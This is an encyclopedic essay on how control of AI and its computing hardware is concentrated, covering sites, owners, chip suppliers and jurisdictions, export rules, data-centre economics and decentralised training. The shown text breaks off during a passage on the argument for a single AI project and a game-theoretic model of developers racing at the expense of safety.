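# Centralised and distributed control of AI, and the risks of concentrating computing in one country

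## What can be concentrated: sites, owners, jurisdictions and decisions

Control of artificial intelligence (AI) is centralised when one body, or a few people, can decide what AI systems do and who may use them, and distributed when many companies, governments and users can make those decisions separately. Advanced AI also depends on large stocks of specialised chips, which can themselves be concentrated in one country. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) cites a Synergy Research Group estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. Some writers welcome concentration because a government can supervise a few developers more easily than hundreds. Others fear what those developers, or the government supervising them, could do with so much control. People on both sides use "centralised" to describe conditions that do not always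 occur together. For example, a company can run one model from thirty countries while making every decision about it in one office.

### Chips, training and weights

A data centre is a building or group of buildings that houses thousands of computers and the power supply, cooling and network links they need. Data centres for AI contain AI chips, which are processors that carry out many simple calculations at once. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images on screens. "Compute" usually means the computing power these chips supply. Because chips differ in speed, analysts measure their total compute in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single H100, a chip designed by the American company Nvidia.

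To train a model, a program passes large amounts of text, images or other data through a network of numbers, called weights, and adjusts them a little at a time until the outputs improve. Anyone with the finished weights and enough chips can run the model, and running it for users is called inference. If a developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and others can run it without the developer. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, and training one takes far more compute than an ordinary organisation owns. Lehdonvirta (2023), in *Behind AI, a massive infrastructure is changing geopolitics*, estimated that one GPU from a good home computer would need about 288 years to train the early 2023 version of ChatGPT.

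Developers get round this by making thousands of chips work as one machine. The chips must exchange results continually, so they usually sit close together, on a site with enough power and cooling for all of them. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) therefore rates training as hard to move. It rates inference as moderately portable, because an operator can copy a model to many places but wants each copy near its users. Both ratings are relative judgements, not measurements.

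The same physical bulk makes compute easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). A large AI data centre is hard to hide. One Microsoft site in Iowa, of the type on which OpenAI trained GPT-4, probably had a power capacity above 100 megawatts, and only about 140 data centres of that size existed in 2023. Inspectors can count chips and check their specifications. Whoever possesses a chip can also stop others from using it, most simply by unplugging it.

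Owners have no such control over an algorithm. Once a paper has been downloaded, further copies cost almost nothing, and removing the original from the web changes little. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Weights fall somewhere in between. A developer can guard them on its own servers, but a theft or leak can permanently end that protection, and a single copy of a model runs on so little compute that regulators would struggle to find the machine. Sastry and colleagues' argument is also strongest for frontier models. They concede that a small specialised model may be dangerous too, and regulators could not find one by looking for a large building.

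### Five things that can be concentrated

Concentration means that a large share of something lies in few hands or places, so the word always needs an object. In AI computing there are at least five:

- sites, the places where the machines stand;
- owners, the companies or states that own the machines and usually run them (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are known as hyperscalers);
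- suppliers, the firms that design and make the chips;
- jurisdictions, the states with legal authority over the place, the people, the company or the transaction;
- decisions, meaning who settles what the models may do, who may use them and when they change.

*Beyond Training* (2026) summarises a scheme by Hawkins and colleagues that distinguishes three levels of control over compute: the territory where it stands, the nationality of the provider and the nationality of the chip vendor. These levels correspond to sites, owners and suppliers. Law needs a separate entry because it can apply to any of them. Richardson and colleagues explain that, under the territorial principle of international law, a state may regulate what happens on its soil. Under the nationality principle, it may regulate its own companies wherever they work, so a data centre's operator can serve as a "jurisdictional hook"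 for a distant government.

Legal control can also depend on who the customer is. Export controls require a government licence before goods, software or technology go to foreigners, and the United States extended its controls on advanced chips in November 2026. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to ship such chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of compute to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country.

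Other writers divide the subject differently. AII's *The Sovereignty Gap in Compute* (2026) proposes seven dimensions, on the ground that buyers are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on "sovereign" compute without an agreed definition of the word. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, go the other way and build a single index:

S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N

Here D, C, M and N are a country's capacities in data, compute, models and norms (local languages and values). Each lies between 0 and 1, and the weights w, which add up to 1, reflect the government's priorities. The index rightly treats sovereignty as a matter of degree. But C rises with total spending on chips, servers and cloud services, however the money is divided among them. Two countries with equal budgets and equal efficiency get the same score for C even if one has bought its own machines and the other has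 paid a foreign company to run them. That difference matters a great deal for control, which is why owners, suppliers and sites need to be considered separately.

Any of the five can be concentrated while the others are spread out. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two thirds of the global cloud market, according to *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026). Their machines are in dozens of countries. In a colocation building, by contrast, many owners keep their machines in one landlord's building. Nearly all these owners depend on the same suppliers, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips.

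Legal reach can also be narrower than geography suggests. In their dataset of 775 data centre projects outside the United States, Richardson and colleagues found that US operators were behind 48% of the investment value. This estimate is rough because they could not identify an operator for another 36%. Finally, decisions can be dispersed even when everything else is concentrated. Five rival developers could rent chips from one owner in one American state, and each would still set its own rules for its own models.

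### A data centre in Kenya

Suppose a US company owns a data centre near Nairobi. Its chips were designed in the US and made in Taiwan, and they run a model that a second US company trained in Texas.

The case is invented, but parts of it are real. Digital Realty, an American data centre company, opened a 6.4-megawatt site in Nairobi on 7 September 2026, according to Benin Web TV's *Digital Realty ouvre un data center de 6,4 MW à Nairobi* (2026). A far larger plan, the $1 billion centre that Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced for Olkaria in 2024, has stalled. Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026) reports that President William Ruto said it would need a third of Kenya's installed capacity of about 3,000 megawatts. The government also held back from committing to the computing purchases that the two companies wanted, according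 to iAfrica's *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead*. Electricity and money can therefore decide where a site is built before legal questions arise.

The table lists the powers each party would have over the imaginary centre. The entries follow from general principles of jurisdiction and from who physically holds what. A contract or treaty could change several of them.

| Power | Kenya | United States | The US owner | Developer, chip firms, Taiwan |
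|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax it | Yes: the property and the profits made there | Yes: through the company that owns it | No | Not the centre itself |
| Search it | Yes: officers can enter, though encrypted data may stay unreadable | Through the owner, by ordering it to hand over data | Yes | The developer sees only what its contract and software allow |
| Switch it off | Yes: by ordering closure or cutting the power | Through the owner, by ordering it to stop | Yes, probably from abroad | The developer may be able to withdraw its model; the machines would still run |
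| Cut its updates | Only bluntly, by blocking network links | Through the owner or the developer | Yes, for the software it manages | The developer can, for the model |
| Refuse replacement chips | Can block imports | Yes, where its export rules require a licence | Can decline to buy | The designer can refuse to sell; Taiwan could stop shipments |

Kenya can act on the building directly, but its power ends at the border. Most of the American government's powers run through companies, which makes them wider but less certain. Both the United States and China have laws that compel their companies to answer official requests for data wherever the data are stored. But Richardson and colleagues warn that a claim of jurisdiction does not amount to control, which depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. Political scientists use the term "panopticon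 effect" for the power of a state at the hub of a network to watch what passes through, as in the search row, and "chokepoint effect" for its power to cut others off, as in the three rows below it.

The powers also take effect at different speeds. A shutdown works at once. A centre without updates keeps running but falls behind, and its software becomes less secure. Refusing to supply chips has no immediate effect and might take years to matter, as old machines fail and newer AI models need more computing power than those machines can provide.

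The chip row depends on American rules that changed recently. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand as countries newly subject to licences for advanced chips. Kenya is not among them, but the control on data centres with Chinese customers applies worldwide and covers changes of use after delivery. If the Nairobi centre began renting large amounts of compute to a Chinese firm, its owner could need an American licence for chips already installed there. Lawyers may contest how far the new authority reaches, because WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that US officials had earlier advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside the export rules.

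The table has no column for Texas because a jurisdiction has little power over a model trained there once the weights have left. After that, what matters is where the developer has its headquarters and whether it still controls the copies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the same rule also removed the American export control on model weights.

### Four hard cases

**One company with sites in ten countries** is an ordinary arrangement. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that researchers found 225 cloud regions, each a cluster of large data centres. The 132 regions with AI chips were spread over 33 countries. If one company runs ten sites of equal size, each in a different country, each host government can search or close a tenth of the total. The company can close all ten, and its home government can order it to. Customers can often choose where their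 own work runs. *Beyond Training* describes regional controls at Amazon and Google, and a setting that lets customers of the AI developer Anthropic keep inference inside the United States. These controls determine where the calculation runs, but the company still controls the model. Dispersing the sites reduces the damage a hostile host government can do, but leaves ownership and decisions as concentrated as they would be in a single building.

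**An international consortium with a single site.** Eight governments pay for one data centre and vote on its use. They share ownership and decisions, but the site is in one member's territory and subject to that member's law. The votes may be equal, but the host can cut the power, and Sastry and colleagues' point about possession applies fully to it. A treaty could exempt the site from local law, which would give the host more to lose from a seizure but would not make one impossible. *Programmable Sovereignty* recommends that states pool compute so that their promises on AI governance are credible and their dependence on others is reversible. With one site, the other seven members would have replaced dependence on a foreign company with dependence on the host. A second site in another member state would probably protect them better than a more generous voting rule.

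An open-weight model can be trained in one country and run everywhere. Training it may require a huge cluster under one state's law, but once the weights are published, neither that state nor the developer can recall them, and anyone with suitable chips can use the model, alter it or strip out its safeguards at modest cost. Decisions about that version are then about as dispersed as they can be, but decisions about the next one remain concentrated, since the developer may keep it closed or never make it, and few others have the compute to train a replacement. Users also still need chips, most of which come through the same few suppliers.

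**A national data centre can depend on a foreign cloud operator.** The state owns the land, the building and perhaps even the chips, while a foreign company runs the software. Kenya may soon have a small example. iAfrica reports that Amazon's cloud business has agreed with the authority behind Konza, a planned technology city, to install its equipment there. American providers sell similar "sovereign cloud" services in Europe, and *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* quotes Amazon and Microsoft promising that customers' data can stay in the region. Singh and Sengupta caution that storing data at home does not stop foreigners from managing or reading it. Cruzes similarly distinguishes legal sovereignty, which concerns jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, the ability to see what the system is doing and act on it.

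Sovereign compute can be defined as computing power that a state can direct and keep running under its own law. It is always a matter of degree, which could be measured by what would still work a month after the operator withdrew its staff and software. A ministry that doesn't know what would still work has secured little beyond having the building in its own country.

In all four cases, control of decisions and the location of machines vary separately, so they raise separate questions. The first is whether few or many people and organisations should control decisions about powerful AI. The most concentrated option is a single project, in which one organisation does all frontier development for a country or an alliance. The stakes are higher if that work leads to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The second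 question is what changes for the machines' owners, and for everyone who relies on the machines, when most of them are under one state's law.

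## How concentrated AI computing is, and what keeps it so

No public register lists the world's AI chips or where they are. Analysts estimate their distribution from company accounts, customs records, satellite pictures and press reports. Their estimates differ partly because they count different things. For example, one country can have three quarters of the world's chips while no single owner has more than about a quarter.

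### Shares by country

In May 2025 the United States had about three quarters of the performance of the world's AI clusters and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI. A cluster is a group of AI chips linked closely enough to work on one task. Germany, Japan and France, all strong in traditional scientific computing, had marginal shares. These figures come from a database that Pilz, Sanders and colleagues describe in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). They compiled it from public reports on individual clusters and estimated that it covered only 10 to 20% of the world total.

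A sample of that kind over-represents countries where companies advertise what they build, and the obvious gap is China. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who used Epoch's data up to July 2025, treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds and left China out of their chart of planned clusters because they knew too little about its plans.

A newer estimate tracks chips instead of buildings. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) used customs records and domestic production data to estimate that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. This method shares few weaknesses with the earlier one, and the two estimates of the American share differ by only three percentage points, so the American figure seems fairly reliable.

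China's share of AI computing is hard to measure because some of its chips are smuggled, and customs records don't count those accurately. For example, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI estimated the smuggled total in two ways, by tracing how chips left legitimate supply chains and by studying the sellers offering them in China. Its estimates ranged from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute, which implies a Chinese total of roughly 2 million at that date. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated about 2.8 million by counting supply. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on the needs of Chinese models, was nearly the same, but ChinaTalk was confident only in the order of magnitude.

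The count also depends on whether compute is assigned to the country that houses it or the country that uses it. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese companies rented about a fifth of their compute abroad in November 2026. About 94% of the rented compute that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants was in three data centres in Johor, Malaysia. Counting compute by location assigns it to Malaysia.

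Two other figures often appear in this debate. The first is the 54% American share that Richardson and colleagues took from Synergy Research Group, which covers large data centres of every kind, including those that store files or run ordinary websites. AI chips are more concentrated than data centres in general, so this figure is consistent with the 75% share. The second comes from GZERO Media, which writes that American and Chinese technology together controls 90% of the world's computing power but gives no definition. Epoch's American and Chinese shares for May 2025 also happen to add up to 90%, but they measure where the machines are, not whose technology controls them. The newer shares add up to 82%.

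These numbers can date quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so two thirds of the stock at the end of that year was less than a year old. Growth has slowed only slightly since then. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter still doubles about every nine months. A country that bought heavily for two years could change its share a great deal.

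### Owners, users and suppliers

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Epoch AI calculated both figures by estimating chip sales by Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, then assigning the chips to buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. The dataset omits some owners. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) describes Chinese customers as one group, so the data can't show how concentrated ownership is inside China. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, which compare chips only by their peak speed at one kind of calculation, so two chips with the same rating may differ in memory and in how well they run a real model.

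Google owned about a quarter of the total and Meta about a tenth. But the companies that own the most chips are not always the ones that train the best-known models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, almost all of it rented. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Much of the rest went to cloud customers, smaller developers and the recommendation systems that choose posts and advertisements. These estimates are more tentative than the ownership figures, partly because Google and Meta do not publish how they divide their chips between frontier AI and other uses.

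The top developers' share of the world's compute may rise quickly. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples, their share will grow by a third annually, reaching about 40% in two and a half years and roughly 80% in five. Epoch offers this as a naive illustration, and it would require spending that today's economy could hardly finance. Still, decisions about how compute is used could become more concentrated even if chip ownership did not.

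There are fewer firms further down the supply chain. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of total AI compute above 60% and finds that TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. The same report counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. That count is less informative because it treats a small server building the same as a campus with hundreds of thousands of chips.

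Economists often summarise such shares in one number, the sum of their squares. If one holder has everything, the index is 1. If ten holders have a tenth each, it is 0.1. For Epoch's May 2025 territorial shares the calculation is:

0.75² + 0.15² = 0.5625 + 0.0225 = 0.585

If several countries share the remaining tenth of the world's compute, it adds very little to the index, which comes to about 0.59. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated when its index is above 0.18. The index varies widely between layers.

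| What is being shared out | Largest shares | Date | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory, from known clusters | United States 75%, China 15% | May 2025 | about 0.59 |
| Territory, from customs and production data | United States 72%, China 10% | 2022 to 2026 | about 0.53 |
| Ownership of chips | Google 25%, Meta 10%, three other hyperscalers 36% | End of 2025 | about 0.12 |
| Use by individual developers | OpenAI 10 to 15%; top five together under half | End of 2025 | probably below 0.1 |
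| Chip brands | Nvidia over 60% | 2026 report | at least 0.36 |
| Manufacture of leading AI chips | TSMC, almost all | 2026 report | close to 1 |

The ownership figure assumes that Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle have 12% each and that all other owners are small. On those assumptions, ownership is about as concentrated as if eight equal companies held all the chips, whereas the territorial index corresponds to fewer than two equal countries. Under competition law, the owners would count as several rivals. The number of rivals matters less to a government that wants to know whose orders the owners must obey, because the five largest all have their headquarters in one country.

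### Data centres outside the United States

American ownership extends well beyond the United States. Richardson and colleagues searched 193 countries and found 775 projects in 123 of them, worth $360 billion in total. They began with an AI search tool, checked each entry by hand, and recorded each site's operator, its funders and the companies' home countries. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024 and included planned projects as well as finished ones.

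American operators accounted for 48% of the investment value but only 18% of the projects, so their projects tended to be more expensive. Among projects with a stated AI purpose, they accounted for 56% of the value and 27% of the projects. Domestic operators accounted for 11% of the total value. In 26 countries, American operators had recorded investment and Chinese operators had none, while in eight countries only Chinese operators did. Every AI project whose GPUs Richardson and colleagues could identify used American designs.

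From these figures they estimate how much of the world's compute the American government could reach through territory or through operators. They take Synergy's 54% for sites on American soil and add 48% of the remaining 46%:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

Using the AI share of 56% instead of 48% gives a result of about 80%. Both calculations combine figures for different kinds of data centre and use investment as a stand-in for computing power. They also assume that American firms run none of the 36% of value whose operator is unknown. American firms run about 75% of the value whose operator is known, and if the same were true of the rest, the first estimate would rise to 88%. But Chinese projects are scarce in public sources, which biases the estimate upwards. The statement that foreign companies operate about 53% of the value also needs a correction, because it counts Chinese companies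 inside China as foreign. Without them, the source's own table gives 49%.

A country may host a data centre that lacks the chips needed for frontier work. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) surveyed the AI chips that large cloud companies offer for rent in each country and divided countries into three classes. "Compute North" countries host chips advanced enough to train powerful models. "Compute South" countries host older or weaker chips, better suited to inference than to training. "Compute Desert" countries have no AI chips in a public cloud.

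Most of the world is in the third class. The later count reported by ITPro found AI chips in the cloud regions of only 33 countries, which would leave some 160 with none. GZERO Media cites an Oxford University count of "AI computing hubs" by company nationality: 87 American, 39 Chinese and 6 European. The total of 132 matches ITPro's number of cloud regions with AI chips, so a hub is almost certainly a cloud region. American and Chinese companies run 95% of the hubs.

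The classes and the hub count leave out private clusters, government supercomputers and chips that a company uses only for itself, so they don't measure a country's total compute. They also treat a small region like a large one. Unlike market shares, though, the classes show what a local university or start-up could rent without sending its work abroad. A researcher in a Compute Desert can still use a model over the internet, but her government has no machines in the country to inspect, tax or requisition.

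### Why the machines gather in one country

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues that speed matters more for attracting data centres than the cheap electricity and tax breaks many governments offer. The paper models the finances of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre, filled with recent Nvidia chips, in ten countries.

The model adds up revenue and costs over twelve years, plus an estimated resale value at the end. It assumes that an owner earns about $10 an hour from each chip at first, the chips are busy 70% of the time, and prices fall as newer chips appear. It discounts future money by about 6% a year, because a dollar next year is worth less to an investor than a dollar now. In the model, the American version of the data centre is worth roughly $10 billion over its life.

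A delay of one year lowers that value by about $550 million. Doubling the price of American electricity costs $441 million, losing the usual state tax incentives costs $338 million, and a moderate tariff on servers costs $172 million. Extra cooling in a hot climate costs only $60 million. Local costs have small effects because computing equipment makes up about 80% of the capital cost, and an Nvidia server costs about the same everywhere.

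The model's main result depends heavily on its discount rate. At 6%, delaying $10 billion of value by a year reduces its present value by about 5.7%, or $570 million, even without accounting for grids or permits. The figure is therefore reasonable for an investor with that cost of capital, but it isn't separate evidence about data centres. It may well be too low for an AI developer, because a developer that gets its chips a year late also trains its next model late and may lose customers to a competitor.

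Build times differ much more between countries than chip prices do. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate about 22 months from project approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The American figure is the midpoint between 18 months for sites that generate their own power at first and 30 months for sites that wait for a grid connection. It is fairly well supported, with data from about twenty large projects. The evidence for some other countries is thin, and the estimate for a grid-connected site in India relies mainly on two projects by one company.

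A year's difference in building time can move a country several places in the ranking. If the American project took a year longer, the United States would fall from second to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. If India built a year faster, it would rise from fifth to second. The baseline leaves out the war in the Gulf, but a separate scenario with a year's delay and higher costs puts the UAE sixth.

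Several other omissions matter for concentration. The timelines exclude the planning and land permits that come before approval, which may be the slowest stage in some countries. Revenue is held constant across countries, although cloud prices for one older type of chip were 23% higher in South Korea than in most of the others. The 100-megawatt site is also too small for frontier training.

The model also assumes that the buyer in every country is a hyperscaler paying with its own cash. This may be its largest omission, because most countries have no such company. The assumption helps explain why the UAE can lead the ranking while the United States has nearly three quarters of the machines. The model compares places where a rich company might build next, without explaining how the rich companies came to be American.

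AI computing stays concentrated partly because it is so expensive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the largest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on compute in 2026, equal to about 2% of American economic output. These companies already had profitable businesses in advertising, software and cloud services, so they could order chips before AI earned much. Chips must also be replaced every few years, so a government that buys one large cluster has to keep spending to keep up.

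Two projects illustrate the difference in pace between the United States and Europe. In June 2025, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips, and the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest for its planned AI "gigafactories", each meant to hold about 100,000 chips. By December, Abilene was running an estimated 100,000 chips, while the Commission was still preparing its formal call for proposals.

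Limited chip supply reinforces the effect of money, because TSMC can make only so many advanced chips and large orders placed far in advance secure most of them. American export rules then restrict which of the remaining buyers can get any. ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for American permission to put 1.12 million advanced Nvidia chips in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. American officials returned the applications without a decision. Under the rules of November 2026, however, a buyer headquartered in the United States can send such chips to those countries without a licence if the exporter reports the shipments monthly.

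China has plenty of power stations and can approve projects quickly, but it lacks chips. Epoch estimates that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that the figure could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't buy foreign memory. Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest, in Tennessee. A Chinese company that wants to train a frontier model therefore has a strong reason to rent computing abroad.

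### Pressures to build elsewhere

The American advantage depends on electricity, which is getting harder to obtain. Epoch expects AI data centres worldwide to need more than 100 gigawatts by 2030. For comparison, the entire American grid has about 1,250 gigawatts of generating capacity. In 2023 a new power source took an average of five years to connect to that grid, up from less than two in the early 2000s. Large transformers, which change the voltage, take more than two years to arrive and sometimes five.

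Developers have installed gas turbines on their own sites, which can bring a data centre into operation a year or more earlier. Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider this a temporary solution. The power is more expensive, the turbines pollute, and one of the largest manufacturers has sold its entire production through 2028. Turbines also become less practical as sites approach several gigawatts.

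Local opposition could also slow construction. Residents worry about electricity bills, pollution and jobs. Developers have so far avoided opposition by building in friendlier states, such as Texas. But legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma, which have welcomed data centres in the past, have proposed bills that would block new ones, and members of Congress have called for a national moratorium. The broadest bans will probably fail, but a few years of local refusals could still remove the United States' advantage in speed. A delay of one year is enough to drop the country to fifth place in the Carnegie ranking.

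Some customers want machines nearby to reduce latency, the time a request takes to travel to a data centre and back. Latency hardly matters to a person waiting for a chatbot to write a paragraph, but it matters a great deal for industrial robots and live translation, and such uses may grow. Many governments also require hospitals, banks or public agencies to keep certain data inside the country, so a cloud company that wants these customers has to build there.

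Latency and data laws mostly affect where inference runs. Training can stay wherever power and chips are available, though copyright law may push it out of some countries that want to host it. Inference will therefore probably spread to more places, while training stays at a small number of sites.

Power shortages could also move training sites abroad. The UAE and a group of American companies plan a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, with an estimated completion date of 2030 in Epoch's database. If the database's very rough estimate of 20 million H100-equivalents proves right, the campus would hold as much AI compute as companies had bought worldwide by the end of 2025. It would lower the share of AI compute located in the United States. The Emirati company G42 is to build the campus, but American companies will help operate it, so ownership and control would change much less than location.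 The same would be true if training sites were spread among allied democracies, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend, as long as the same few companies built them.

### Spreading one training run over many places

A more radical way to disperse AI computing would be to split a single training run among distant sites. If many small owners could combine their chips over the internet, training a frontier model might not require a giant campus or company. The main obstacle is communication between the sites.

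In the usual training method, many groups of chips hold copies of the same model. Each group processes a different portion of the training data and calculates how the weights should change. The groups then combine their results so that every copy makes the same change before the next step begins. A training run takes many thousands of steps. The groups exchange results over very fast cables when they are in one building, but between cities the exchange can take longer than the calculation.

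Consider a model with 100 billion weights, each stored in 2 bytes. One full set of changes comes to 200 billion bytes, or 1,600 gigabits. Over a link that carries 10 gigabits per second, it takes

1,600 ÷ 10 = 160 seconds

to send the set once, ignoring all overhead. Suppose the calculation itself takes 10 seconds per step. If the sites exchange results at every step, and the chips wait for the transfer, they stand idle for 94% of the time. If the sites exchange results only once in 500 steps, the delay averages 160 ÷ 500 = 0.32 seconds per step, and the idle time drops to about 3%.

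Training with rare exchanges needs a different procedure, since the copies of the model change separately in the meantime. Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the best-known version in *DiLoCo* (2023), short for "distributed low-communication" training. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same weights and its own portion of the data.
2. Each site trains alone for a fixed number of steps, such as 500, and adjusts its copy in the ordinary way.
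3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with, and sends the difference to the others.
4. The sites average these differences and use the average to update the original shared weights. All sites then begin the next round from the result.

With k sites, shared weights θ at the start of a round and weights θᵢ at site i after its local steps, the average difference is

Δ = (1/k) × Σ(θ − θᵢ)

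Suppose one weight starts at 0.50 and two sites lower it to 0.40 and 0.44. The drops of 0.10 and 0.06 average 0.08, so simple averaging would set the shared weight to 0.42. DiLoCo's "outer" update also keeps some of the direction of earlier rounds, known as momentum, so a weight that has been falling for several rounds may drop a little further than the average.

In the original experiments, eight groups of chips trained small language models about as well as the usual method, with 500 times less communication. The largest model had only 400 million weights, far below frontier size. Communicating less also means that the sites train alone for longer, so their copies of the model drift further apart, and an average of very different copies may be worse than any of them. Adding sites makes this drift harder to control.

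Later teams took the approach much further. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on one trillion tokens (pieces of words) using machines on three continents. Covenant-72B followed in 2026, with 72 billion weights and about 1.1 trillion training tokens. Its organisers let anyone with suitable hardware join or leave during the run, and compressed the updates so ordinary internet connections could carry them. By a common rule of thumb, training compute is proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so Covenant-72B used about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1.

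Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier runs, and that their compute had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with roughly fivefold for frontier runs. The gap would close in about five years if both rates continued, but twentyfold growth is much easier from a base of a few dozen machines. To sustain it, organisers would soon have to find participants with hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to spare.

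A company that owns several campuses is in a much better position because it can lay or lease private fibre between them, choose matching chips and trust every site. At 10,000 gigabits per second, the 160-second exchange takes 0.16 seconds. Google trained its first large Gemini model across more than one data centre in 2023. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025), Epoch AI sketched a 10-gigawatt run over about two dozen sites and found it technically feasible. Such a design is meant to draw electricity from many parts of the grid at once, but one company would still own the chips, choose the data and keep the weights.

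Only a pool of independent owners disperses control, but it faces problems that a single company does not. Participants may drop out, send faulty updates or try to sabotage the model, so the organisers have to check the work of strangers. Whoever writes the software and selects the data may also end up with most of the influence. Participants can refuse to contribute chips to a training run they object to, but the run continues if enough others remain.

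The hardware needed to take part is another barrier. In standard DiLoCo, each site must store the whole model and the running totals that training requires, which together take about 16 bytes per weight in a common setup. For 100 billion weights, that is 1.6 terabytes, the memory of twenty H100 chips, plus space for the calculations themselves. A university or small cloud company could afford this, but not a household. A pool on the scale of a frontier run would need many members with far larger clusters, most of which belong to the five hyperscalers.

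## The case for one AI project or a few

The case for leaving frontier development to one project, or to a few under close supervision, has four premises:

1. Developers who race one another cut back on safety.
2. The more developers there are, the likelier it is that one of them does something reckless.
3. Every additional developer gives dangerous capabilities another way to spread.
4. If development has to slow down, a few organisations can agree on it more easily than many.

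These premises do not all lead to the same policy, and someone can accept one of them but doubt that merging developers is the best response. For example, a merger would end a race between two companies, but a rule that binds both might also end it.

### Racing and safety

If the first developer of very powerful AI gains an enormous advantage, every developer has a reason to hurry, and safety testing takes time. A careful company may also fear that its caution will let a careless one win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race between the United States and China would leave less time for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The race would also draw money away from safety research and encourage secrecy.

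*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns the argument into a mathematical model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

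A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ describes the technology. When µ is small, the teams' capabilities are close, and a small cut in safety can decide the race.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so all choose the same s. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e, because the team's own success replaces a rival's. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. In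 equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

s × e / µ = 1/n, so s = µ / (e × n)

Safety cannot exceed 1, so teams take full precautions whenever µ is at least e × n. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(e × n), which rises with the number of teams because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose from its own carelessness.

In one of the other two cases, each team knows only its own capability x and chooses safety s = x/(en − e + 1), so weak teams take the largest risks. In the other, everyone's capability is public, and the leading team sets its safety to its lead over the second team, divided by e, so it takes risks when the second team is close behind. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster when µ is 1.

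| What the teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
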